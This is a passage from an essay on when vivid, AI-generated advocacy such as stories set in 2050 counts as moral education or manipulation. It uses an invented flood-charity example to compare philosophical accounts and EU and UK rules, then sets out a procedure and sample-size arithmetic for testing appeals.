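Shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Members of the two groups later met and wrote a joint article about their many points of agreement, including the value of more transparency from AI companies. They could do this because each side had written down what it expected and why.

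## When vivid persuasion is moral education and when it is manipulation

Unlike the written forecasts about AI, a letter from 2050 or a film of a burning house moves people while mostly leaving out the reasons. Some thinkers believe such material can teach people something that figures can't, while others believe it makes people worse at helping. Even its defenders accept that some vivid stories are manipulative, but there is little agreement about which ones or why.

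### Stories as moral education

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Poetic Justice* (1995) and *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about what matters. Someone who feels compassion judges that another person's suffering is serious and undeserved, and that the person matters. On this view, a reader who knows how many families a flood will displace and feels nothing has not fully understood what the number means.

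One of Nussbaum's examples comes from Dickens's *Hard Times*. A teacher tells a girl called Sissy Jupe about a town of a million people where only 25 starve to death in a year, and asks what she thinks of that proportion. Sissy replies that it must be just as hard on those who starve, however many others there are. Her teacher thinks the answer is wrong, though Sissy hasn't disputed the figure. She has noticed that saying "only 25" makes it easy to overlook how much each of those people suffers.

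Nussbaum, who doesn't want novels to replace statistics, asks readers to feel as Adam Smith's impartial spectator would, who cares about the people involved but has no personal stake in the outcome, and to test their reactions in discussion with others. By that standard, a letter from a stranger in 2050 is better moral education than a letter from the reader's own child. In the trial with American parents, the stranger's letter also raised empathy at least as much as the child's.

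Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the experiments with Rokia's story, defends vivid stories on different grounds. He argues that people become numb to suffering as the number of victims grows. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than 4,500 refugees in a camp of 250,000. A single image can overcome this numbness for a while. After newspapers published a photograph in September 2015 of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned, a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees received more than a hundred times as many donations a day as in the week before. The surge faded within weeks. Slovic concludes that feelings are too unreliable to depend on alone, and that laws and institutions should take over where feelings fail.

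### The case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels, to a spotlight that brightens whatever it points at and leaves everything else dark. He argues that empathy favours people who are close, attractive or similar to us, and that it is insensitive to the number of people affected. He does not object to compassion, which he describes as caring about people's welfare without sharing their pain.

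Bloom cites a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which empathy for one child made people less fair to others. Participants learned about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with almost three quarters of those who had first imagined how she felt.

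Bloom also thinks that empathy is a poor guide to climate policy, because people can easily picture a driver who struggles to pay a fuel tax, while the people whom inaction will hurt are still abstractions. Supporters of vivid scenarios could answer that a letter from 2050 makes those future people easier to picture. Bloom could reply that both sides can produce sad letters, and that comparing them is a bad way to choose a tax rate.

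Other researchers doubt that people have to choose between feeling and reasoning. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists, who try to give where the evidence suggests it will do most good, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists reported giving 15.6 per cent of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the public 3.7 per cent. Effective altruists generally did better on reasoning and organ donors on empathy, but both abilities were associated with more impartial and effective helping. People who had both were often the most willing to help in this way.

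These are correlations among unusual people, so they don't show that a moving letter would make an ordinary reader more impartial. But they are evidence against the claim that empathy necessarily makes people partial. Law and colleagues also point out that empathy affects whether people give at all, which matters as much as where the money goes.

Bloom and Slovic both draw on the early experiments with single victims, most of which did not replicate in larger tests, so both their cases are weaker than they seemed ten years ago. The evidence that people respond too little to numbers has held up better, and it supports both Slovic's view that figures alone don't move people and Bloom's view that we can't rely on feelings to set priorities. Neither would object much to a story that includes the numbers, but Bloom's objection is much stronger when the story replaces them.

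### Why a scenario is harder to judge than a report

A story about a town flooding in 2050 can't be false in the way that a report of 400 homes flooding last year can, because its author claims only that the flood could happen. If the town stays dry, the author can still say that the story was a warning.

Such a story can still give readers a false picture of the risk, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Readers may take the events as typical of what experts expect, when the author chose them from the extreme end of the range. The victim may be unrepresentative, such as a drowned child in a town where most of the people at risk are elderly tenants. A story that contrasts a flood wall with a flooded street also leaves out other options, such as moving the lowest houses or spending the money on protection from heatwaves.

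### A flood charity's four appeals

An invented example helps to show how the accounts of manipulation differ. Suppose that a charity wants to build a flood wall for a coastal town. Published projections give a 30 per cent chance that, by 2050, a flood will put a metre of water into the lowest streets, and the wall would cut this to 10 per cent. The projections also give a 0.5 per cent chance of a sudden night flood that would drown people in their beds. The charity considers four appeals:

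- The **matched story** follows a family in 2050 who carry their furniture upstairs as water fills the ground floor. The charity labels it as AI-generated fiction and gives the odds with and without the wall.
- The **extreme story** puts the same family in the night flood, and the daughter drowns. The charity labels it as fiction but gives no odds.
- The **tailored story** returns to the likelier flood, with its label and odds, but gives the daughter the name and age of the reader's own child. She wheezes from the damp, because the charity has bought data showing that the reader looks up asthma advice at night. It doesn't mention the data.
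- The **fake survivor** is Elena, an AI-generated woman who describes losing her son in last year's flood. The charity presents her as real.

### Bypassing reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) explains why the common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason is hard to turn into a definition. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be the clearest cases, if they worked as well as people imagine. But if manipulation has to bypass deliberation completely, guilt trips and exaggeration don't count, and neither does the fake survivor, because a donor who believes in Elena still reasons well from a false belief.

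A looser definition would count any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons as manipulation. All four appeals would then be at least partly manipulative, and so would many things that seem harmless. The encyclopedia's examples include graphic pictures of what smoking does, even if they tell smokers nothing new, and moral arguments that ask people to imagine themselves in the place of the person affected. Dressing up for a job interview would also count.

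One response is to accept that emotions can be part of good reasoning. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which emotional appeals are fair, as the definition of manipulation was supposed to do. Some recent accounts avoid the word "bypass". Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks that manipulators turn a person's ability to reason against that person's own efforts to respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such accounts have to specify which of the many kinds of reason they mean, such as moral or self-interested reasons.

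### Leading people astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting, and defines manipulation as trying to move a lever away from that setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, and should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should fit the situation and make facts stand out only as much as those facts matter.

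Whether vivid persuasion is manipulative depends on the speaker's aim. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this non-rational moral persuasion, but not manipulation. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker wanted the listener to feel more than the facts warranted. The matched story is therefore fair as long as the charity thinks the concern it arouses fits the risk.

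It is less clear how much fear fits a risk, but a good rule would let fear grow with both the likelihood and the size of the loss. This is better than Noggle's suggestion that negative emotions suit someone who wants a thing to be true and thinks it false or unlikely. Read literally, that suggestion would make it inappropriate to fear a 30 per cent chance of a flood, because the house will probably stay dry. Yet even a modest chance of losing a home is a good reason for some fear.

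For Noggle, the ideal settings are whatever the influencer believes they are, just as a liar is someone who asserts what he believes is false. Whether the extreme story is manipulative therefore depends on what the charity's director believes. A director who sincerely believes that the night flood is coming is not a manipulator, but one who leaves out the odds because they would calm people down is. Another of Noggle's examples is similar, with a charity that doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries.

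This is also the account's greatest weakness. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone, although he may be doing something worse. By the same reasoning, a director who never looks at the projections can't be manipulating anyone. Some philosophers avoid this result by using objective standards, so that the extreme story is manipulative if the fear is excessive, whatever the director thinks. But then a person can manipulate others without knowing it, which Noggle finds hard to accept.

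Whether the tailored story is manipulative depends on whether the reader's worry is relevant. Noggle describes a man who reminds his partner that she may lose her job, so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family to visit for the holidays. This is manipulation because her job has nothing to do with that choice. But damp from a flood could harm a child with asthma, so on Noggle's account the charity may only be pointing out something that matters to this reader.

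### Hidden influence

That conclusion will strike many people as wrong, because the charity secretly used the parent's private searches. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, can explain why. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which means deliberately steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. People who find out later feel "played", because they realise they didn't understand their own motives. The weakness may be a bias that nearly everyone has or a fear particular to one person, which data about that person can reveal.

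The tailored story fits this definition closely. The parent thinks the wheezing child is a coincidence, so she can't allow for the tailoring's influence on her. The American parents who read letters from 2050 were in a different position because they had supplied their children's names and ages themselves.

The extreme story is harder to classify. Its readers know that a charity wants their money and is trying to alarm them. They could look up the projections, but few would, and it is unclear whether a fact counts as hidden if they could find it in ten minutes. Susser and colleagues argue that the way information is framed can be manipulative if it exploits a mental shortcut such as the availability heuristic.

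Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because people can manipulate each other openly. The target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on and gives in anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, and that a person who sees the influence can weigh it like any other consideration. That underestimates guilt, which doesn't go away when people recognise its source. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also worries that if manipulation ends once people notice it, the burden falls on the audience to become more alert instead of on the manipulator to stop.

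Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions. Klenk and Hancock answer in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than assume it. A donor who has cared about flooding for years and gives because of the tailored story may be both manipulated and fully autonomous.

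### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), a manipulator wants to be effective and doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. In one of his examples, a politician gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment herself, and would have used any other tactic that won more votes. She manipulates her voters on Klenk's account but not on Noggle's, since they end up with sound beliefs.

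Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, accepts that a picture or a display of emotion can help people see why they should act, even without an argument. For such influence not to be manipulative, the influencer must be someone who would have dropped the method if it hadn't revealed reasons, and the method must actually reveal some. By the second test, a charity that sincerely tries to inform people but does it badly is a manipulator, which seems harsh. Klenk's later work keeps only the requirement about why the influencer chose the method.

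Klenk's account suits AI because it doesn't require a bad intention. Suppose the charity has software write a thousand letters, tests them on small groups, and sends out whichever raises the most money. Nobody meant to mislead readers, but the charity never checked whether the winning letter gives them a good reason to donate. On this account, the charity manipulates its readers even if the winner happens to be the matched story.

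Two readers could then receive identical letters, one manipulative and the other not, and be unable to tell which was which. The account may also be too broad. Most fundraisers choose what works, and Klenk accepts that all generative AI could count as manipulative on his view, which would make the term useless for telling good systems from bad. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. This test works well for the flood charity. Its extreme story fails because a writer who wanted people to understand the risk would have given the odds.

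### A definition for AI output

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation by what an AI system produces. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change someone's mind by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's independence or the quality of their decision.

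El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes account of relevant feelings, so a moving story can be legitimate even though it is neither a fact nor an argument. On their definition, it is manipulative only if it also exploits a bias or misrepresents something and is likely to make the decision worse. The matched story does neither. It mixes a moving scene with evidence, and the researchers admit that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client in the same conversation.

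The definition is practical because people can apply it without knowing anyone's intentions. Researchers could show the extreme story to a sample of readers and ask how likely they think such a flood is. If the typical answer is 20 per cent when the published figure is 0.5 per cent, the story has made their judgement worse.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table gives the likely verdict on each appeal.

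| Account | Matched story | Extreme story | Tailored story | Fake survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, in the loose sense | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Noggle | Fair | Manipulative if the director thinks the fear excessive | Fair if the worry is relevant | Manipulative |
| Susser and colleagues | Fair | Unclear | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Klenk | Fair if chosen to show readers their reasons | Almost certainly manipulative | Depends on why the charity tailored it | Manipulative |
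| El-Sayed and colleagues | Fair | Manipulative if it distorts readers' judgement | Depends on its effect on readers' judgement | Manipulative |

The accounts largely agree about the matched story and the fake survivor, except for the loose version of bypassing reason, which condemns too much to be useful. They disagree about the other two cases because the charity conceals a fact about floods when it uses the extreme story and a fact about its own dealings with the reader when it uses the tailored one. Accounts based on whether people end up with a true picture of the risk will be stricter about the extreme story, while those based on whether people can see what is influencing them will be stricter about the tailored one.

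The charity could easily fix both faults. It could print the odds beside the extreme story, which is still worth telling because a 0.5 per cent chance of a flood that kills 200 people amounts to one death on average. It could also tell the parent which data it had used. Many parents would then be angry, but more about privacy than manipulation. The charity might not lose much by giving up tailoring, since personal information added very little to persuasiveness in the largest study of political persuasion by AI.

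### Four tests for a fair appeal

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, identifying the feature that makes people suspicious is often more useful than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. Several such features can be tested for.

**Fitting emotion.** The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. This rule would stop a cynical director but not a panicking one, so it helps to check what the audience believes as well. No formula gives the right amount of fear for a 30 per cent chance of a flood, but if readers greatly overestimate that chance, their fear probably rests on a mistake. Dry reports can fail the same test. A table of projections that leaves people thinking the flood wall is pointless has also misled them, and a vivid story might bring them closer to the truth.

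**Openness about method.** The charity should be willing to tell readers how it made the appeal and what it hopes to achieve. The tailored story and the fake survivor would both fail this test. The political chatbot lost influence once people saw its instructions, so its influence had probably depended partly on their not knowing its aim. Openness isn't enough, though, because a charity could tell readers it was going to make them feel guilty and then do so.

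**Acceptance on reflection.** An appeal passes this test if readers who learned everything about it would still be content that it had moved them. Donors who believed Elena was real would not be. The test captures the feeling of having been played, but successful persuasion can bias readers' answers. Klenk imagines an AI system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they approve of what it did to them. A parent who now lies awake over floods may likewise feel grateful for the warning, however exaggerated it was. A better test would be to describe the method to people who haven't read the appeal and ask whether they would accept it.

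One test is whether campaigners would accept the same methods from their opponents. Suppose a residents' group thinks the wall costs too much and sends out a story set in 2050 about a boy who dies because the town spent its hospital budget on concrete. The story doesn't include the odds of this happening. If the charity would call this unfair, it can't defend its own extreme story. The test exposes double standards, but a ruthless campaigner who welcomed lies from everyone would still pass. It also favours whichever side can afford to send more letters.

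A story can pass one test and fail another. The tailored story gives accurate odds and could arouse reasonable concern, but the charity would not want to explain how it wrote it. The charity could fully disclose how it made the extreme story and still mislead readers about the risk. A charity's story should therefore have to pass all four tests. The first is the most important for future scenarios because readers can't check a story about 2050 against events.

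### Whether a good cause changes the verdict

A charity might argue that a little manipulation is justified if it helps build flood walls that save lives. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong once everything is considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which most people would approve of. One explanation is that manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations, such as saving many lives, can outweigh it. Another is that manipulation is usually wrong but in some situations not wrong at all, as when a footballer fools a defender. Marcia Baron combines the two explanations.

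On each of these views, manipulation for a good cause is still manipulation, even when the cause excuses it. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating customers, but for a benefit that justifies it. Noggle's account is a partial exception because it measures an appeal against what the influencer thinks is appropriate. Someone who believes passionately in a cause will think more fear is appropriate, so their appeals are less likely to count as manipulative. This is a reason not to let campaigners judge their own appeals.

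If manipulation always counts against an action, a charity that manipulates needs to show that no fair method would have worked. This is harder for the flood charity, which has years, an audience that is free to listen, and the matched story, than for the interrogator, who has an hour and a hostile prisoner. The charity would also have to show that the unfair version works better, and there is little evidence that it does. In the experiments on charity appeals, stronger emotion often did not raise more money. Any extra money might otherwise have gone to other charities, some of which could have used it to save more people.

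Manipulation also does harm when it leaves nobody materially worse off. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and uses a bad one as readily as a good one. A donor who gives £20 because of Elena may have paid for a useful wall, but the charity took away the donor's chance to decide based on what was true. If the donor finds out, the charity will have more trouble persuading people the next time it has a real survivor or a real forecast to show them.

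## Rules for advocacy groups

Much of what philosophers would call manipulation in the flood charity's appeals is legal. The European Union has gone a long way towards banning such manipulation, and its rules show why a ban is hard to write. Lawmakers want to stop people from passing off invented survivors as real without restricting fiction.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on how to apply it. An organisation breaks the ban only if all of these are true:

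- It sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by greatly reducing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- That decision significantly harms them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The charity deceives donors by presenting Elena, an AI-generated survivor, as real, and some give money they would otherwise have kept. The ban probably still would not apply, because it requires significant harm. Financial loss counts as harm, and the number of victims matters, but the Commission also expects the harm to be serious for each person. If a thousand donors give €20 each because of Elena, they lose €20,000 in total, but probably none of them suffers significant harm. The ban could apply if Elena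 persuaded a pensioner to give away their savings.

A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Regulators don't have to show that the AI weakened these people's ability to make an informed decision, but they must show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Commission accepts that harm that is minor for most adults can be significant for a child.

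The Act is stricter than Noggle's account of manipulation because a harmful effect is enough, even without intent. A director who never looked at the projections therefore has no excuse. The Act also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which answers Klenk's point about guilt trips. The Commission contrasts this with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as people get accurate information and know that someone is trying to influence them. The matched story, which has a label and gives the odds, is lawful persuasion. The extreme story is more doubtful, but it is still legal under Article 5 if there is no significant harm.

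The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it governs how traders treat consumers, so a plain request for a donation may fall outside it. Taking money by lying can still be fraud under national law.

### Labels for images, film and text

The labelling duties in Article 50 of the same Act have applied since 2 August 2026, although an amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

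Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of the Act, which requires organisations that make a deepfake with AI to disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count anything that could plausibly exist as "existing". Elena is therefore a deepfake even if no real woman looks like her, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

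It is less clear whether a realistic film of the flooded town in 2050 needs a label. The town exists and the family could exist, but nobody would mistake the film for a recording. However, the Commission thinks fully AI-generated actors are likely to mislead viewers even in a feature film, so a charity would be wise to assume the film needs a label.

A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the AI content, but can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The fiction has to be obvious to the audience, and if a work both informs and entertains, the Commission wants the ordinary label. A charity that adds real flood odds to its film, as it should, may lose the lighter treatment. This means little extra work, since the ordinary rule requires only a clear notice when people first see the film, and again later if they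 are likely to join partway through.

Charities can often avoid the duty by using images that don't look like photographs. A cartoon is not a deepfake. The Commission also gives the example of a television presenter who walks through real mountains while an AI animation in the background shows the glaciers retreating, which is not a deepfake either.

The deepfake rule does not cover writing, but a separate rule requires organisations to label AI text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, including environmental protection. The Commission exempts fantasy novels. A letter from Pat falls between these two categories because its narrator is invented but its political subject is real. Text needs no label, however, if someone with relevant knowledge has checked its substance, including the facts, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

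Personalised letters that nobody at the charity has read may need neither a label nor a check, which is a gap in the rules. Text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and each of these letters has one reader. If the letters did count as published, they would not qualify for the exemption, because software writes a new version for each supporter. The exemption lapses if AI changes the substance of a text after a person has approved it.

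Other details matter to campaigners:

- A group outside the EU has to comply if it expects people in the EU to see its deepfake, which includes posting it on the open internet.
- A charity that hires an agency and leaves all decisions about AI to it is not responsible for the label. The agency is.
- Volunteers who act for a charity are covered, but private individuals who post their own films are not.
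- A charity that offers a chatbot under its own name, such as a character from 2050, may have to design it so that users know they are talking to AI.
- Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, so a charity can legally keep using its old synthetic portraits without one.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. If a charity with an income of €400,000 counts as such an enterprise, its maximum fine is €12,000.

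Organisations can also sign a voluntary code of practice on labelling, which the European Commission published in June 2026. Following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication. Groups that don't sign have to explain how their own methods meet the law and can expect more questions. Doing so is harder for a small volunteer group than for an organisation with a compliance officer.

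Even with a perfect AI label, the extreme story would give no hint of how unlikely the night flood is.

### Political advertising

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It can cover paid messages designed to influence how people vote or whether a law passes, so a charity that pays to promote a story set in 2050 in support of a flood bill may have to comply.

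The advertisement must be labelled as political and include an explanation of any targeting, including the use of AI. According to the European Commission's summary of the rules for online targeting, campaigners may use only data that they collected from the people concerned, with their explicit consent. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, or target anyone a year or more below voting age. The tailored story would break these rules if it asked parents to support the bill, because the charity bought data about their searches for asthma advice. If it only asked for money towards the wall, it might not count as political, and parents would have to rely on general data protection law.

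Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 and blamed the regulation. Meta also stopped selling advertisements on social issues. A large party can still reach people through the news, but a small campaign group may have no other cheap way to reach strangers. A law meant to inform the public can therefore reduce the number of groups the public hears from.

American state laws are narrower. At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Most only require a label when an advertisement shows a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said. Many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election, or only if the maker intended to harm the candidate.

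Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative non-profit, Citizens for Sanity, released six advertisements with AI-generated content in June 2026, months before the ban would have applied. They mocked James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, and one showed him in a dress, singing about giving hormones to children. The advertisements appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times.

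Most of these laws don't apply to a story about a flooded town, because it doesn't depict a candidate. They also wouldn't have applied to most of "Beat Biden", because its images of closed banks and empty streets didn't depict anyone's actions. Extending the laws to imagined futures would be difficult, because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody sued.

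British law bans political advertising on television and radio, including appeals to change the law. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight in a case brought by an animal rights group. The majority accepted that the ban stops wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate. The close vote shows how hard it is to limit the influence of money on debate without also restricting charities.

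The table shows how these laws would probably treat the flood charity.

| Law | Labelled story set in 2050 | Elena, presented as real | Tailoring with bought health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Legal | Illegal only if significant harm is likely | Illegal only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Realistic film probably needs an AI label; checked text does not | Needs an AI label | No rule |
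| EU political advertising regulation | Needs a political notice if it is a paid appeal for a vote or law | Same | Illegal online if the appeal is political |
| Most US state laws on AI in campaign advertisements | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### Charity and advertising codes

Britain's codes for fundraisers and advertisers deal more directly with whether an appeal gives a fair picture. The Code of Fundraising Practice forbids charities to mislead people by exaggeration or omission, or to put undue pressure on them. The advertising code requires evidence for factual claims and genuine testimonials, unless the testimonials are obviously fictitious. It allows advertisers to cause fear or distress only for a good reason and not to excess.

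Elena would break both codes, while the matched story should comply with both. The extreme story might break both, because it leaves out the odds and uses a drowned child to frighten people about a very unlikely event. The codes therefore cover a fault that Article 50 does not, but their enforcement is weak. Both regulators can publish criticism, and the advertising regulator can tell a charity to withdraw an advertisement, but neither can fine it. The advertising code also exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum, so a political party could publish the extreme story with less risk than a charity.

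Bond, the network of British aid organisations, makes five recommendations specifically about AI images. Charities should publish a policy on when they use such images, train the staff who make them, avoid imitating photographs, involve the communities they depict, and show more than children, poverty and crisis. Bond wants communities to help shape the prompts and to approve the final pictures, because otherwise the images reflect the assumptions of staff in a distant office. It recommends training because staff have to choose the skin colour, clothes and setting of an invented person, and those choices affect how people see a real community.

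These reasons are sensible, but they rest more on principle and public comments than on experiments. Consultation can also take several weeks, which a charity that uses AI because it can't afford a photographer may not be able to spare. But AI is cheap partly because nobody has to ask the people in the picture, and a charity should not count skipping that step as a saving.

Some organisations have set stricter limits. To protect the privacy of real girls, Plan International used AI images in a 2023 campaign, but in 2025 it adopted guidance advising against using AI to depict individual children. Political consultants are more permissive, though divided. FiftyPlusOne describes a survey in which 68 per cent of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an advertisement entirely with AI if the campaign disclosed it, compared with 56 per cent of Democratic and 41 per cent of nonpartisan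 consultants. Without disclosure, the figures were 20, 11 and 6 per cent.

### A procedure for making a scenario

The law should not go further and ban scenarios for being improbable. Early warnings often look improbable, and an official with the power to ban a scenario could also ban a warning that embarrasses the government. It is safer to expect campaigners to show their evidence and let the public judge it. The flood charity could do this in eight steps.

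1. Source every factual claim. Someone links each detail, such as the metre of water, to a published projection or marks it as invented. There is good evidence for this step, because persuasive AI systems make many false claims and audiences rarely notice.
2. State the odds and the time frame, both for the story and for the wider danger. The charity could write that water will fill the lowest streets by 2050 in about 30 of 100 futures without the wall, and in 10 with it. Counts like these are sometimes easier to judge than percentages, but none of the trials of AI-written futures tested whether printed odds correct readers' beliefs.
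3. Show an alternative future. This includes what happens with the wall and what else the money could do, such as moving the lowest houses. The evidence for this step is mixed, and after the results of the letters from 2050, a few factual sentences may do better than a second story.
4. Label the story as fiction and as AI-made, and state who is behind it and what they want. EU law requires part of this, and the rest is mainly a matter of principle, though a fuller notice of this kind weakened a chatbot's influence more than an AI label did.
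5. Involve the people in the story. Tenants of the lowest streets could read the script and ask for changes. This rests on principle. Nobody can consult the residents of 2050, so the charity should not invent political opinions for them.
6. Limit personal targeting. The charity can write to everyone in the town without buying data about their searches. The reason is privacy, but the evidence also suggests that the charity would lose little.
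7. Protect children and people whom the story could distress. The charity keeps frightening scenes away from children, warns adults before they start, and tells them where to find help. It leaves recently flooded streets off the mailing list. This is mostly principle, though research on fear gives a practical reason to end with something that readers can do.
8. Test the appeal for false beliefs as well as donations. Experiments have repeatedly found that emotion, belief and giving change separately, so the money raised can't show whether readers understood the risk.

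The steps can conflict. To spare people who have just lost their homes, the charity has to know where they live, although a list of flooded streets is much less intrusive than a record of someone's searches. Experts disagree about the odds of some dangers, including an AI catastrophe. For these, a campaign can give the range of published estimates and say who made them, or admit that nobody knows the odds.

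Fundraisers may object that stating a scenario's odds and the alternatives to it will weaken the story and reduce donations. This is possible, but nobody has shown it. A charity whose appeal raises money only while readers misunderstand the risk is misleading its donors, which is a more serious problem than the appeal's style.

A volunteer group may not manage all eight steps. Providing sources, odds and labels takes a few hours and almost no money, so even the smallest group has little excuse for skipping them. Consultation and testing matter more as the audience grows and the story becomes more frightening.

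### Testing an appeal before sending it

Suppose that the flood charity wants to know whether a story raises more money than plain facts. It randomly assigns people to read one or the other, gives each of them a few pounds, and records how much they donate. It wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, the number of people it needs in each group is about

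2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD, the charity needs about 1,570 people per group. For 0.23 SD, it needs about 300.

Most charities could only afford a test with 300 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 SD, the average for fundraising techniques, would take roughly 2,450 per group. If the story's true effect is 0.1 SD, the smaller test has less than a one in four chance of detecting it. Any effect it did detect would be overstated, because a difference between groups of that size has to reach about 0.16 SD to be statistically significant.

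A small test is much better at revealing false beliefs, which can be large. Suppose that the charity tests three versions on 300 people each, with these invented results:

| Version | Average donation | Readers who think the fatal night flood has at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | £2.30 | 20% |
| Matched story | £2.40 | 22% |
| Extreme story | £2.60 | 48% |

The extreme story raised 20p more on average than the matched story. If donations have a standard deviation of £3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference is −28p to +68p, so the charity still doesn't know which story raises more. A charity that looked only at the money would have chosen the extreme story, even though it clearly misleads many more people. The gap in false beliefs is 26 percentage points, with an interval from about 19 to 33.

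The group that reads plain facts is important because some people overestimate the danger before they read any story. The charity should also ask whether readers think the family is real, who they think sent the appeal, and what they think their money would do. It should count everyone in their assigned group, including those who stopped reading, and ask the questions again a few weeks later. It should decide beforehand how much misunderstanding it will accept, because a fundraiser who has already seen the donations will be tempted to be lenient.

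Even 30 interviews are useful. If one reader in ten misunderstands the story in the same way, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 will do so (1 − 0.9³⁰). The charity can then rewrite the confusing passage and test it again. If none of the 30 misunderstands the story, up to about one reader in ten could still do so.

At £1.50 per person, the test would cost £1,350 with three groups of 300 and about £7,000 with three groups of 1,570. Several small charities could share the cost of the larger test and publish the results, rather than each paying to learn the same thing.

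No affordable test will find rare but serious distress. If none of 300 readers reacts badly, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 1,000 people in a mailing to 100,000. The charity should therefore keep the warning and the contact for help even if the test went well.

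## Rules for AI systems and their developers

The eight steps apply to the charity, but the company whose AI writes the story also has choices to make. The same model may write for both the charity and opponents of the wall, while also answering unrelated questions from thousands of other people. How far the developer should restrict the model depends on who decided to persuade people and who knows about the attempt.

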